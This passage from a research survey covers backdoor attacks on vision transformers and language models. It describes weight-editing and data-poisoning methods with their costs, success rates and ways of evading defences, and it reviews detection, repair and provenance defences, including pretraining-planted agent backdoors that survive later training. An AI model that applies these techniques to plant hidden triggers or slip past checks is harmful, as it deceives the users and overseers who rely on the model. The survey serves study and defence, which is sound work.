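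The attacker then has to preserve that coordinate's value through the intermediate blocks. Each block only adds to a token's previous vector, so the attacker can do this by suppressing almost everything those blocks would add to the coordinate. In the last block, one neuron detects when the value is high and moves the class token towards the target class.

| Model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Loss (points) | Attack success rate | Editing time |
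|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 72.13% | 70.93% | 1.20 | 99.85% | 3.62 ms |
| DeiT-Small | 79.83% | 79.36% | 0.47 | 100.00% | 3.26 ms |
| ViT-Base | 80.99% | 79.67% | 1.32 | 100.00% | 2.70 ms |

The DeiT-Small result shows that the earlier failure was not due to a general resistance to weight editing, since both attacks started from the same published model. An attacker would spend far less time editing the model file than downloading it. The editing time hardly depends on model size, and was shortest for the largest of the three models.

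Shen and colleagues also built a version with three trigger patches, any two of which activate the backdoor. It took 43.55 milliseconds to plant in DeiT-Small. They switched off parts of the attack one at a time, which directly tests the explanation for the failed transfer. Without the edits that write the trigger's evidence into the class token, success with two patches fell from about 98% to 4.17%. Without the protection of the reserved coordinate, success was still 67.95%, but average clean accuracy dropped from 78.23% to 53.28%, and the model classified nearly a third of the pictures that should not have activated the backdoor as the target class. The attack therefore needs to get the signal into the class token, while isolating that signal mainly protects the model's normal behaviour.

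Lv, Yue and colleagues' method is slower than DF-LoGiT but lowered accuracy less. A ViT lost 0.34 points, about a point less than ViT-Base lost under DF-LoGiT. The gap is approximate because the two groups started from models with slightly different accuracy. Still, an attacker with an hour and some unrelated pictures may have good reason to train the model rather than edit it. Shen and colleagues conclude in their ICML summary that this kind of attack on a published model file is practical. Their experiments support that for three models, although nearly all the results use one target class, "goldfish".

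### The price of access

Computing time costs too little to prevent any of these attacks. Zhao and colleagues cite a price of $3.93 an hour for an Nvidia A100, a faster card than the RTX 3090. At that rate, 23 hours for the Trojaning Attack would cost about $91, and 166 seconds for DBIA 18 cents. The attacker's access to the training data, the model file or the memory of a running machine matters more than the cost of computing.

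In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million pictures, for about $60. Many large picture collections are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the web domains on these lists have expired, and someone who buys them can serve different pictures from the ones the dataset's makers saw.

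For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 pictures, so each would cost less than a fifth of a cent. Subramanya and colleagues poisoned only 600 pictures in their ImageNet experiments, but those were 0.05% of the data, five times the share here, and Yuan and colleagues' white-square attack failed at 1%. The buyer also can't change the captions, which are already in the list, and would have to choose domains whose captions suit the attack. The $60 therefore buys a place in the training data but doesn't guarantee a working backdoor. A dataset's makers can block the substitution by publishing a checksum for each picture, provided that users check it and discard pictures that have changed.

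The attacks need the following resources. Times come from different machines and settings, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Attack | Data | Attacker's computing time | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning with a visible or blended trigger | Ability to add pictures to the training data; about $60 for 0.01% of a web-scale collection | Almost none, because the victim trains the model | None |
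| Hidden-trigger poisoning | Ability to add pictures to the training data | Time to optimise the poisoned pictures | Read access to the pretrained network |
| Trojaning Attack | None from the original task | About 23 hours on DeiT (estimate); 87 hours reported for a face-recognition network | Read and change |
| DBIA | 2,000 unrelated pictures | 166 seconds on DeiT; up to 30 minutes on ViT | Read and change |
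| Surrogate-data attack of 2023 | A few thousand unrelated pictures | 3.58 to 71.6 minutes on ViT | Read and change |
| TrojViT | 384 test pictures from the model's task | Cost given as 213 changed weights on DeiT-Small | Read and change, in the file or in memory |
| Replacing an attention head | 1% to 20% of the training data, or unrelated data; validation pictures to choose the head | Training a small one-head transformer | Read and change, plus altered normalisation code |
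| DFBA | None | Less than a second on convolutional networks; failed on DeiT-Small | Read and change |
| DF-LoGiT | None | 3 to 4 milliseconds with one trigger patch; 44 with three | Read and change |

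## How well backdoored vision transformers can be detected and repaired

An attacker can plant a backdoor easily, so a victim's safety depends largely on finding or removing it. How well a defence works on ResNets and ViTs is also evidence about the two architectures. If a defence works on a ResNet but fails on a ViT, the networks may process the trigger differently, or the defence may rely on a component that the ViT lacks.

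### Defences built for convolutional networks

Karayalçin and colleagues write that existing defences work well on convolutional networks but do significantly worse on vision transformers, citing BackdoorBench and its online results for CIFAR-100. For that benchmark, Wu and colleagues ran 16 defences on four networks, including ViT-B/16. But in their paper they illustrate the defence results with a ResNet at a poisoning rate of 5%, and leave the full results to a supplement and the website. On that ResNet, most defences weakened the backdoor without a large loss of clean accuracy, and most did much worse on TinyImageNet than on the three smaller datasets.

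Three of the benchmark's pruning defences need information from batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature using averages over many pictures. A standard ViT has no such layers because it rescales each token separately, so these defences would have to be redesigned to work on it. Their failure on a ViT would therefore not mean that backdoors are better hidden in transformers.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared the architectures more directly by testing 16 defences against five attacks on three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16. The clearest contrast on CIFAR-100 came from Trap and Replace, which tries to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces. It left an average attack success rate of about 7% on the convolutional DenseNet-121 and about 51% on ViT-B/16. This gap somewhat overstates the advantage of convolutional networks,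 because DenseNet-121 was the method's best case and its results on the other networks were unstable. On MNIST, the difference was in clean accuracy, which many defences preserved on the convolutional networks but lowered considerably on ViT-B/16.

On ImageNet, the choice of architecture mattered much less than the size of the task. Almost every defence either left the backdoor working or ruined the model, whichever network it protected. The exception was Metasift, which selects clean examples from suspect data before training. It reduced attack success to 1% or less on all four networks, with clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. Subramanya and colleagues found a similar problem with STRIP, an older defence that blends each input with random clean pictures and treats unusually stable predictions as a sign of a trigger. On ImageNet, its results for stamped and clean pictures were too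 similar to separate reliably, including on ResNets.

Metasift is no help to Alice, who downloads a finished model and never sees its training data.

The weaker results on ViT may partly reflect how researchers develop defences. Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 defence papers and found that ResNets were the most common test models and that over 73% of the defences had been tried on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Methods tuned on ResNets and small images could easily work less well elsewhere, even if transformers were no harder to protect.

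One defence adapted for ViTs supports this explanation. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* describes a training method that adds a decoy branch to the network, intended to absorb the backdoor. When the branch was built for ViTs from six transformer blocks instead of convolutional layers, attack success fell to about 1% or less on three sizes of ViT, with little loss of clean accuracy. The test covered only BadNets patches at a poisoning rate of 10%. Wu and colleagues found on a ResNet that heavier poisoning can make a backdoor easier to remove, so the 10% rate may have favoured the defence.

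### Dropping and shuffling patches

Doan and colleagues designed a defence around the way a ViT responds to missing and rearranged patches. The defender makes many altered copies of each incoming picture and counts how often the predicted label changes:

$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq f(R_i(x))\}.$$

Here $f$ is the network, $R_i$ is the $i$-th random alteration, and the bracket equals 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. The defender counts label changes separately for copies with some patches dropped and copies with all patches shuffled.

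Dropping random patches from copies of a picture exposes a patch trigger because some copies lose the trigger and return to their original label. If the trigger fills one cell of an 8 by 8 grid and the defender drops 10% of the cells, each copy has about a 10% chance of losing it. Over 20 copies, the chance that at least one loses it is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. A clean picture should keep its label in most copies, so frequent label changes are suspicious.

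With shuffling, by contrast, a low count of label changes is suspicious. Shuffling breaks up an object such as a dog or a bridge, which usually changes the label, but a trigger spread over the whole picture survives in the pieces, so the network continues to predict the target class.

To set the limits, the defender runs both tests on fewer than 1,000 clean pictures. The method flags a new picture if its dropping count is above the 90th percentile of the clean counts or its shuffling count is below the 10th percentile. The defender therefore doesn't need to know which kind of trigger to expect.

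The table gives results for two of the five networks. The blended trigger is ReFool, which imitates a reflection in glass.

| Trigger and dataset | ViT, triggers detected | ViT, false alarms | ResNet18, triggers detected | ResNet18, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 90.08% | 0.52% | 88.80% | 10.67% |
| Patch, traffic signs | 94.89% | 1.22% | 93.80% | 10.01% |
| Patch, TinyImageNet | 95.80% | 35.25% | 99.00% | 43.52% |
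| Reflection, CIFAR-10 | 90.00% | 16.80% | 48.90% | 10.70% |
| Reflection, traffic signs | 84.10% | 4.40% | 80.20% | 3.40% |
| Reflection, TinyImageNet | 90.90% | 12.30% | 12.00% | 4.00% |

For patch triggers, the method detected about as many stamped pictures on ResNet18 as on ViT, but it raised more false alarms on ResNet18. A ViT usually still recognises a clean picture with patches missing, as Naseer and colleagues had found, whereas a ResNet often changes its prediction. The defence thus benefits from the transformer's resistance to occlusion, and the backdoor itself need not work differently in the two networks to explain these results.

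The share of reflection triggers the method caught differed between networks, especially on TinyImageNet. Doan and colleagues suggest that ViTs learn to recognise such a trigger wherever its pieces end up. The advantage varied among transformers, and with DeiT on CIFAR-10 the method detected only 66.80% of reflections.

False alarms matter more than they may seem to, because most inputs are clean. If 100 of 10,000 incoming pictures carry a patch trigger, then at the ViT's CIFAR-10 rates the defender catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 51 clean pictures. At its TinyImageNet rates, the defender catches 96 but wrongly flags 3,490 clean ones.

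Doan and colleagues' TinyImageNet results contradict their statement that the method wrongly flags less than 3% of clean pictures on transformers. The 35% is also hard to reconcile with their thresholds. The two tests together should flag no more than about 20% of similar clean pictures, because at most 10% of the clean counts can lie above the 90th percentile and at most 10% below the 10th. The experiment may have used different thresholds, or the test pictures may have differed from those used to set the thresholds.

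A defender can use the same tests to clean a poisoned dataset by training a network for 50 passes, using it to find and remove suspicious training pictures, and then training again. Against the patch attack, this cut the success rate on ViT to 10.01% on CIFAR-10 and about 0.5% on the other datasets, close to what guessing would give. It worked nearly as well on convolutional networks, but they lost more clean accuracy because the filter also discarded good pictures. On TinyImageNet, ViT's clean accuracy fell from 86.46% to 85.57%, while BiT's fell from 80.99% to 72.34%.

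Another group got weaker results from filtering inputs to finished models. In *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024), patch processing reduced the success rate of Doan and colleagues' own attack to below 41%, but the rate for Subramanya and colleagues' attack stayed high. The group was promoting a competing attack, so it had little incentive to make the defence work as well as possible.

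### Covering the region the network relied on

Subramanya and colleagues try to find the trigger and cover it. For each incoming picture, the defender computes a map of how much each region influenced the predicted class. The defender then smooths the map, covers the small area with the highest value and runs the network again. If the trigger was in that area, the network should now predict the picture's original label.

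For transformers, they computed the map with a version of attention rollout that also uses gradients, and for convolutional networks they used Grad-CAM. They tested the defence against the hidden-trigger attack on ImageNet, where the trigger and the covering square were each 30 by 30 pixels. The overlap score in the table is the area the two squares share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

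| Network | Overlap | Success before | Success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 61.40% | 16.40% | 79.04% | 76.94% |
| CaiT | 0.66 | 81.60% | 31.00% | 81.72% | 74.20% |
| PatchConv | 0.27 | 38.40% | 14.40% | 80.26% | 76.00% |
| VGG16 | 0.19 | 55.00% | 49.00% | 71.59% | 58.95% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.07 | 41.80% | 42.60% | 66.67% | 55.37% |
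| ResNet-50 | 0.039 | 34.80% | 37.20% | 73.94% | 63.54% |

On ViT-Base, the overlap score of 0.47 means that the defence covered about 64% of the trigger, assuming the covered area and the trigger are squares of equal size. This was usually enough to disable the trigger, and the share of attacked pictures labelled correctly rose from 21.4% to 66.0%. On ResNet-50, the score was 0.039, so the defence covered less than 8% of the trigger and mostly covered other parts of the picture.

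The blocking square sometimes covered the object. In an attack meant to make ResNet-50 classify mountain bikes as iPods, blocking raised the success rate from 42% to 62% and lowered accuracy on clean mountain bikes from 74% to 38%. The square had probably hidden part of the bicycle and left the trigger in view.

Blocking reduced the attack's success by 24 points on PatchConv, a convolutional network with attention only in its final pooling step. The defence therefore does not need a full transformer. Some attention near the output may be enough to provide a usable map.

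Subramanya and colleagues tried two alternatives to Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 to check whether the mapping method caused the contrast with convolutional networks. The attack's success rate after blocking stayed between 42% and 43%. They conclude that the architecture prevents localisation, but three failed methods are not enough to prove that. A fairer comparison would use one method on both architectures, such as covering each part of the image in turn and recording how the output changes.

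The defence doubles the running time because each picture passes through the network twice. It also requires guessing the trigger's size, although every square tested, from 10 to 70 pixels wide, lowered the attack's success rate.

Blocking is much less effective against triggers that have no single location. On ViT-Base, it reduced the success rate of WaNet's warp only from 41.8% to 36.0%, while covering a random area instead reduced it to 39.6%. The success rate of a blended cartoon trigger fell from 86.0% to 65.2%.

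A victim who controls training can get better results by blocking important regions during training too, which discourages the network from relying on any one small area. The best version left out the tokens for those regions. With this training, the hidden-trigger attack succeeded on 42.0% of stamped pictures without the test-time defence and on 8.0% with it. Accuracy on clean pictures of the source classes after blocking was also higher, at 82.67% compared with 73.20% for ordinary training.

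### Detecting a backdoor from the weights alone

Both methods examine individual pictures. Karayalçin and colleagues proposed a check of the model file that needs no pictures and takes about a minute per model.

The check looks for a shortcut between the early layers and the answer. In the final layer, each class $i$ has a vector $c_i$, and the class's score rises when the class token moves in that direction. Early layers normally deal with simple features and have little reason to write directly along the direction of one class. A backdoor may give them such a reason. For each class, the defender therefore computes $|c_i^{\top}W|$ for the matrices $W$ through which the early layers write their output, and derives a score $s_i$ from the entries above a threshold $t$. The model is suspect if the highest score stands far above the second highest:

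$$Z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{second}}}{\max(\sigma, t)} > 3,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all scores except the highest. The class with the highest score is then the likely target.

Karayalçin and colleagues tried the check on BackdoorBench's backdoored ViT-B/16 models. It easily detected WaNet and BPP, an attack that reduces the number of colours in a picture. SSBA's hidden pattern was often borderline, and the check failed completely on patch triggers such as TrojanNN's. This agrees with their finding that information about faint, distributed triggers reaches the class token in earlier layers than information about patches does.

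The check works on some of the triggers that image blocking handles badly, but its results depend on the threshold and on how many layers the defender includes. WaNet stood out under many combinations of these settings and SSBA under fewer, and a defender with an unknown model cannot tell which combination is right. Karayalçin and colleagues also warn that an attacker who controls training and knows about the check could evade it fairly easily.

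A defender who finds a backdoor still has to repair the model. Removing the internal direction described earlier could repair it, but the defender would first have to reconstruct the trigger.

### Newer attacks

Newer attacks withstand several of these defences, according to both Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *MEGATRON*, and Shen and colleagues. Shen and colleagues tested the three-patch version of DF-LoGiT on DeiT-Small:

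| Defence | Success with two trigger patches | Success with all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.30% | 100.00% |
| Fine-Pruning | 92.51% | 100.00% |
| Patch processing, from Doan and colleagues | 93.14% | 100.00% |
| Image blocking, from Subramanya and colleagues | 14.38% | 98.82% |

Neural Cleanse also failed, flagging "pencil sharpener" as the suspicious class when the real target was "goldfish". These figures come from one attack on one model, but they suggest that a clean result from any of these tests does not prove a model is safe.

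### Published models and provenance

All of these detection rates come from models and datasets that researchers poisoned themselves. They measure how well a method finds a backdoor that is known to exist, not how many models in public collections contain one. Shen and colleagues write that a capable attacker could spread backdoored models through public hubs.

Backdoored weights also differ from malicious code in a model file. Some file formats, including Python's pickle, can contain code that runs when a user loads the model. Such code can steal passwords or install other software, whatever the network's weights are. A malware scanner may recognise it, and a format that stores only numbers prevents it. Neither precaution helps against a backdoor in the weights, because the weights are only numbers. Malicious code in a model file is also not evidence that the network is backdoored.

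A model hub could run the weight-based check on its whole collection. At a minute per model, one computer could check 10,000 ViTs in about a week. But the check would miss patch triggers, and even a false-alarm rate of 1% would leave 100 clean models to investigate.

Shen and colleagues recommend stronger controls on where models come from and whether anyone has altered them. In the simplest version of such a control, Bob signs a cryptographic checksum of his model file, and Alice compares it with the checksum she computes from her downloaded file. Changing even one weight changes the checksum, so the comparison would expose Eve's altered copy however well she had hidden the trigger. Alice must get Bob's checksum or signing key through a channel that Eve does not control, since an insider at the hub could replace a checksum displayed beside the file.

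A matching checksum proves only that Alice has the file Bob released. If someone poisoned Bob's training data, or a malicious service trained the model for him, he will sign a model that already contains the backdoor. Records of the data and who did the training can help an investigator trace the source of the backdoor, but they do not reveal the trigger. Checking the file also misses an attack like TrojViT when it changes the weights in a running server's memory. To catch that, the operator would have to recheck the loaded weights while the model is in use.

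## Evidence from language models

Researchers planted backdoors in text transformers well before anyone reported one in a vision transformer. Later studies of language models also provide evidence on how many poisoned examples an attacker needs and whether a defender can find a backdoor in a published model without knowing the trigger.

### A rare word that survives fine-tuning

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) describes an attack on BERT, a text transformer whose pretrained weights developers download and adapt to their own tasks. The attacker can change the weights only before the download. The victim then fine-tunes all of them on clean, labelled text, so the backdoor has to survive training that the attacker does not control. This is a harder test than Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign backdoor had faced.

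The triggers were short, rare strings such as "cf". The attacker wanted BERT to label any text containing them as positive, non-toxic or not spam, for example to get abuse or junk mail past a filter.

Fine-tuning can erase a backdoor when the two goals pull the weights in different directions. Let $L_P$ be the loss on texts with the trigger and $L_{FT}$ the loss on the victim's task. One fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ changes $L_P$ by approximately

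$$-\eta\,\nabla L_P(\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla L_{FT}(\theta).$$

If the gradients conflict, their product is negative, so $L_P$ rises and the backdoor weakens. Kurita and colleagues therefore penalised such conflicts while planting the backdoor. They also gave each trigger word a new starting vector, the average of the vectors for ten words that indicate the target class, such as "great" for a positive review.

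Choosing rare words helps the attacker because BERT stores a separate vector for every entry in its vocabulary. Training on a sentence directly changes only the vectors of the words in it. If "cf" never occurs in the victim's data, its vector stays almost as the attacker left it.

The table gives attack success rates after the victim's fine-tuning, measured on texts outside the target class. "Simple poisoning" means training on triggered texts without the two additions. In the last column, the victim fine-tuned with a higher learning rate and smaller batches.

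| Task | Attacker's data | Simple poisoning | Full method | Full method, faster fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | The victim's own | 100% | 100% | 63.1% |
| Sentiment | Other reviews (three collections) | 14.5–100% | 100% | 50.0–55.8% |
| Toxicity | The victim's own | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity | Other comments (two collections) | 74.2–79.5% | 96.7–100% | 81.7–91.3% |
| Spam | The victim's own | 97.1% | 57.8% | Not reported |
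| Spam | Other emails | 97.3% | 60.5% | Not reported |

In an untampered BERT with ordinary fine-tuning, the same trigger strings produced the target label 0.4% to 7.3% of the time. When the attacker did not know the victim's data, the attack was just as effective on sentiment classification and only slightly less effective on toxicity detection.

Spam filters were much harder to backdoor. Simple poisoning had higher success rates than the full method, but it cut the filter's score on clean email from 99.0 to 41.0 out of 100. The full method kept the score at 98.8 when the attacker had the victim's data, but with other emails the score fell to 68.8, a drop the victim would surely notice. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam contains such strong signals, like repeated talk of getting rich quickly, that one odd word cannot easily outweigh them.

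Faster fine-tuning weakened the sentiment backdoor considerably and lowered the accuracy of the victim's model by only one or two points. The defence is partial, because the model still classified half the attacked reviews as positive.

Kurita and colleagues also proposed checking for triggers by adding each word in the vocabulary to a set of sample texts and looking for rare words that change the label unusually often. The triggers stood out clearly in sentiment and toxicity classification, but less clearly in spam detection. An attacker could make the results harder to interpret by using meaningful words as triggers. In one experiment, the triggers were the names of five technology companies, and the attack still succeeded every time.

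*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces word triggers in text classifiers to 2019 and describes two attacks from 2021 that used a sentence's style or grammatical structure as the trigger, rather than special words. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) aims to make backdoors in models like BERT more resistant to fine-tuning, and cites another 2021 attack that worked regardless of the task the victim fine-tuned the model for.

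### Why this did not settle the question for images

The explanation for why rare-word triggers survive fine-tuning does not apply to a ViT. A picture has no vocabulary, and the network multiplies every patch by the same matrix, so fine-tuning on clean pictures changes the weights that process the trigger. A defender also cannot list and test every possible patch. Unlike a word, which is either present or absent, an image trigger can be too faint for a transformer to learn easily.

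The tasks also differed. Kurita and colleagues' classifiers chose between two labels, so any error on an attacked text was a success for the attacker, whereas an attack on an ImageNet model has to produce one particular label out of 1,000. The BERT experiments also included only transformers, so they did not address how vision transformers compared with convolutional networks, which was part of the uncertainty in 2021.

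The separation between research communities probably also contributed. Kurita and colleagues took the idea of a backdoor from image research, citing *BadNets* and the *Trojaning Attack*. When Lv and colleagues tested vision transformers, they compared their attack with those two image attacks, not with the work on BERT.

### A few hundred documents

The attacker in Kurita and colleagues' study edits the model's weights. An attacker who can only put text on the web depends on a developer collecting it for pretraining. This is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment). Earlier studies had assumed that such an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the attack's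 success depends on that percentage.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They compared the perplexity of the model's text (how unpredictable its tokens are) with and without the trigger, and counted an increase above 50 as a success.

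The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though it had trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The table shows what share of the training data that is, and how many documents the attacker would have needed if the share, and not the number, had to stay the same:

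| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

At the 0.1% poisoning rate that earlier work had assumed, the attacker would need about 155,000 documents of this length for the largest model. A fixed percentage requires more poisoned documents as the dataset grows. If the required number is constant instead, larger training sets make the attack easier, because they offer more places to insert the same few hundred documents.

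The image experiments could not show whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. When Yuan and colleagues lowered the poisoned share of ImageNet, the number of poisoned pictures fell too. Separating the two effects requires datasets of different sizes. Souly and colleagues tested only text, so it is still unknown whether a constant number of poisoned pictures would be enough to backdoor a vision transformer regardless of dataset size.

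Their smaller experiments support the main result. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with poisoned text that made it switch from English to German. Success rates were similar whether poisoned examples made up 0.1% or 5% of the data, or a share in between, once the model had trained on the same number of them. Putting many poisoned examples in each batch was less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to a backdoor that caused an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests.

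Two studies of fine-tuning found that the success of a backdoor attack depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern in 161 training runs on one model. Near the threshold, whether the backdoor formed depended on chance differences between runs.

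The rule that a backdoor needs a constant number of poisoned examples has exceptions. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) studied poisoned data that led a model to mention a chosen subject. In that study, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the share of poisoned examples mattered. The rule seems to fit a simple link between a fixed trigger and a behaviour better than it fits a diffuse preference.

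Gibberish is also a simple behaviour, which Souly and colleagues chose because they could measure it straight after pretraining. It is a nuisance, and a user would notice it at once. Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 documents can plant anything subtler, or that the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. When they trained the German-switching model further on clean text, the backdoor slowly faded.

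### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data makes the attack much stronger. If only the number of poisoned examples mattered, clean data should not strengthen the attack.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. Models can pick up traits from such data when they share starting weights with the model that generated it, but this copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists for users with other names or no name to the training data, the copy answered in German on 72.0% of prompts mentioning Michael and on none of the others.

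Longer training does not explain the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists gave a success rate of at most 4.0%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so nothing indicates which of them goes with German. Training takes the easier route and links German to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the task without German, and the name becomes the better predictor. The model predicts that a prompt with the trigger will bring out this fraction of the behaviour:

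$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how difficult it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30)$, or 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples reduces the last term to 0.015 and raises $L$ to 76%.

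With unlimited clean data, $L$ approaches $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding, since all their models trained on far more clean text than poison. However, the formula doesn't capture the effect of extreme dilution. In the real experiments, the backdoor weakened again once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example.

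The effect also occurs in networks that are not transformers. Clarke and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, with 500 poisoned pictures of the digits 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the label 7. They then added the patch to pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits they had never poisoned. The network classified 9.8% of these pictures as 7, and 60.5% after 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4 were added to the training data. On the digits they had poisoned, the patch almost always worked, with or without the clean pictures. The clean data therefore helped the backdoor spread to new digits but was not needed to plant it.

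Most of the image-poisoning experiments already included plenty of clean pictures, so this result doesn't cast doubt on their success rates. It matters more to a developer who screens a suspicious batch of data by training a model on that batch alone. The batch could look harmless in that test and still plant a backdoor in a model trained on the full dataset. The evidence so far comes from small models, and the clean data had to resemble the poison for the backdoor to form. Models trained with general instructions instead of the clean number lists produced no German.

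In the *SilentCall* experiments, clean data also helped the attacker by keeping the behaviour tied to the trigger. Of the 36 successfully backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

### Survival through later training

Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that some planted backdoors survive standard safety training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) used this finding as a starting point for work on detection. Hubinger and colleagues had planted their backdoors through fine-tuning, so it remained unclear whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would also survive.

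Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor planted during pretraining can survive later training on clean data. They poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining collection of 100 billion tokens to plant a harmful command. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer. This training included fine-tuning on examples, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning.

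With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning and on 92.7% at the end, so the later stages did not reduce the rate. The final rate was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. All three trained on the same amount of text, which suggests that larger models retain such a backdoor better. These rates are higher than the success rate of a single attempt, because a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. A rate of 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7% figure.

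The other trigger reached only 10.5% on the largest model. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough to produce gibberish, it worked on 1.4% of prompts. The number of documents needed evidently depends on the trigger, the behaviour and the training that follows.

Specialised methods remove backdoors better than ordinary safety training does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well even when its internal activations are disturbed. In the models tested, this improved backdoor removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger. Pruning is less promising. When Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed half the attention heads from backdoored language models in *ToxScreen*, the success rate of one kind of backdoor fell from about 21%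 to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. A backdoor that changed the tone of answers was no easier to remove than the models' general abilities.

### Scanning published models

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for open-weight language models that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger and no training. It relies on the observation that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples unusually well. When prompted with only the formatting markers that normally precede a user's message, these models often reproduce those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 such outputs, extracts recurring strings as candidate triggers and adds each one to the start of ordinary prompts.

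It then scores the candidates, partly by attention. If the candidate has $X$ tokens and the whole input has $N$, the attention score is

$$\frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij},$$

where $\bar A_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, averaged over heads and a range of layers. This is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, and a low value is suspicious. The other two signals are a sharp drop in the randomness of the model's output and a departure from its normal answer.

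Bullwinkel and colleagues found that trigger tokens attend to one another while the prompt largely ignores them, which produces two separate triangles on a map of attention weights. This is almost the opposite of many image attacks, where the trigger draws attention from the rest of the picture. The trigger's triangle is partly due to the models' design, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a trigger at the start has little else to attend to. The prompt's lack of attention to the trigger is the informative part of the pattern.

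BERT behaves more like the image networks than like text generators. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in a backdoored BERT, a small set of heads concentrates on the trigger. The difference may come from how each model produces its answer. BERT and ViT both read the label from a class token, which has to collect information about the trigger. A text generator can attend to the trigger while it writes the answer, without passing the information through the prompt.

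The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that insert security flaws into code. It raised no false alarm on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20% would get the same result about one time in 18. The detection rates combine all the signals, so they do not measure attention's contribution separately. For the code backdoors, the last step measured security flaws in the output, so the defender has to suspect that kind of behaviour.

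The scanner benefits because part of the true trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token did so about half the time. Hughes and colleagues found that triggers based on meaning can be similarly imprecise. A backdoor trained on various ways of referring to Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in some cases 97% of the time.

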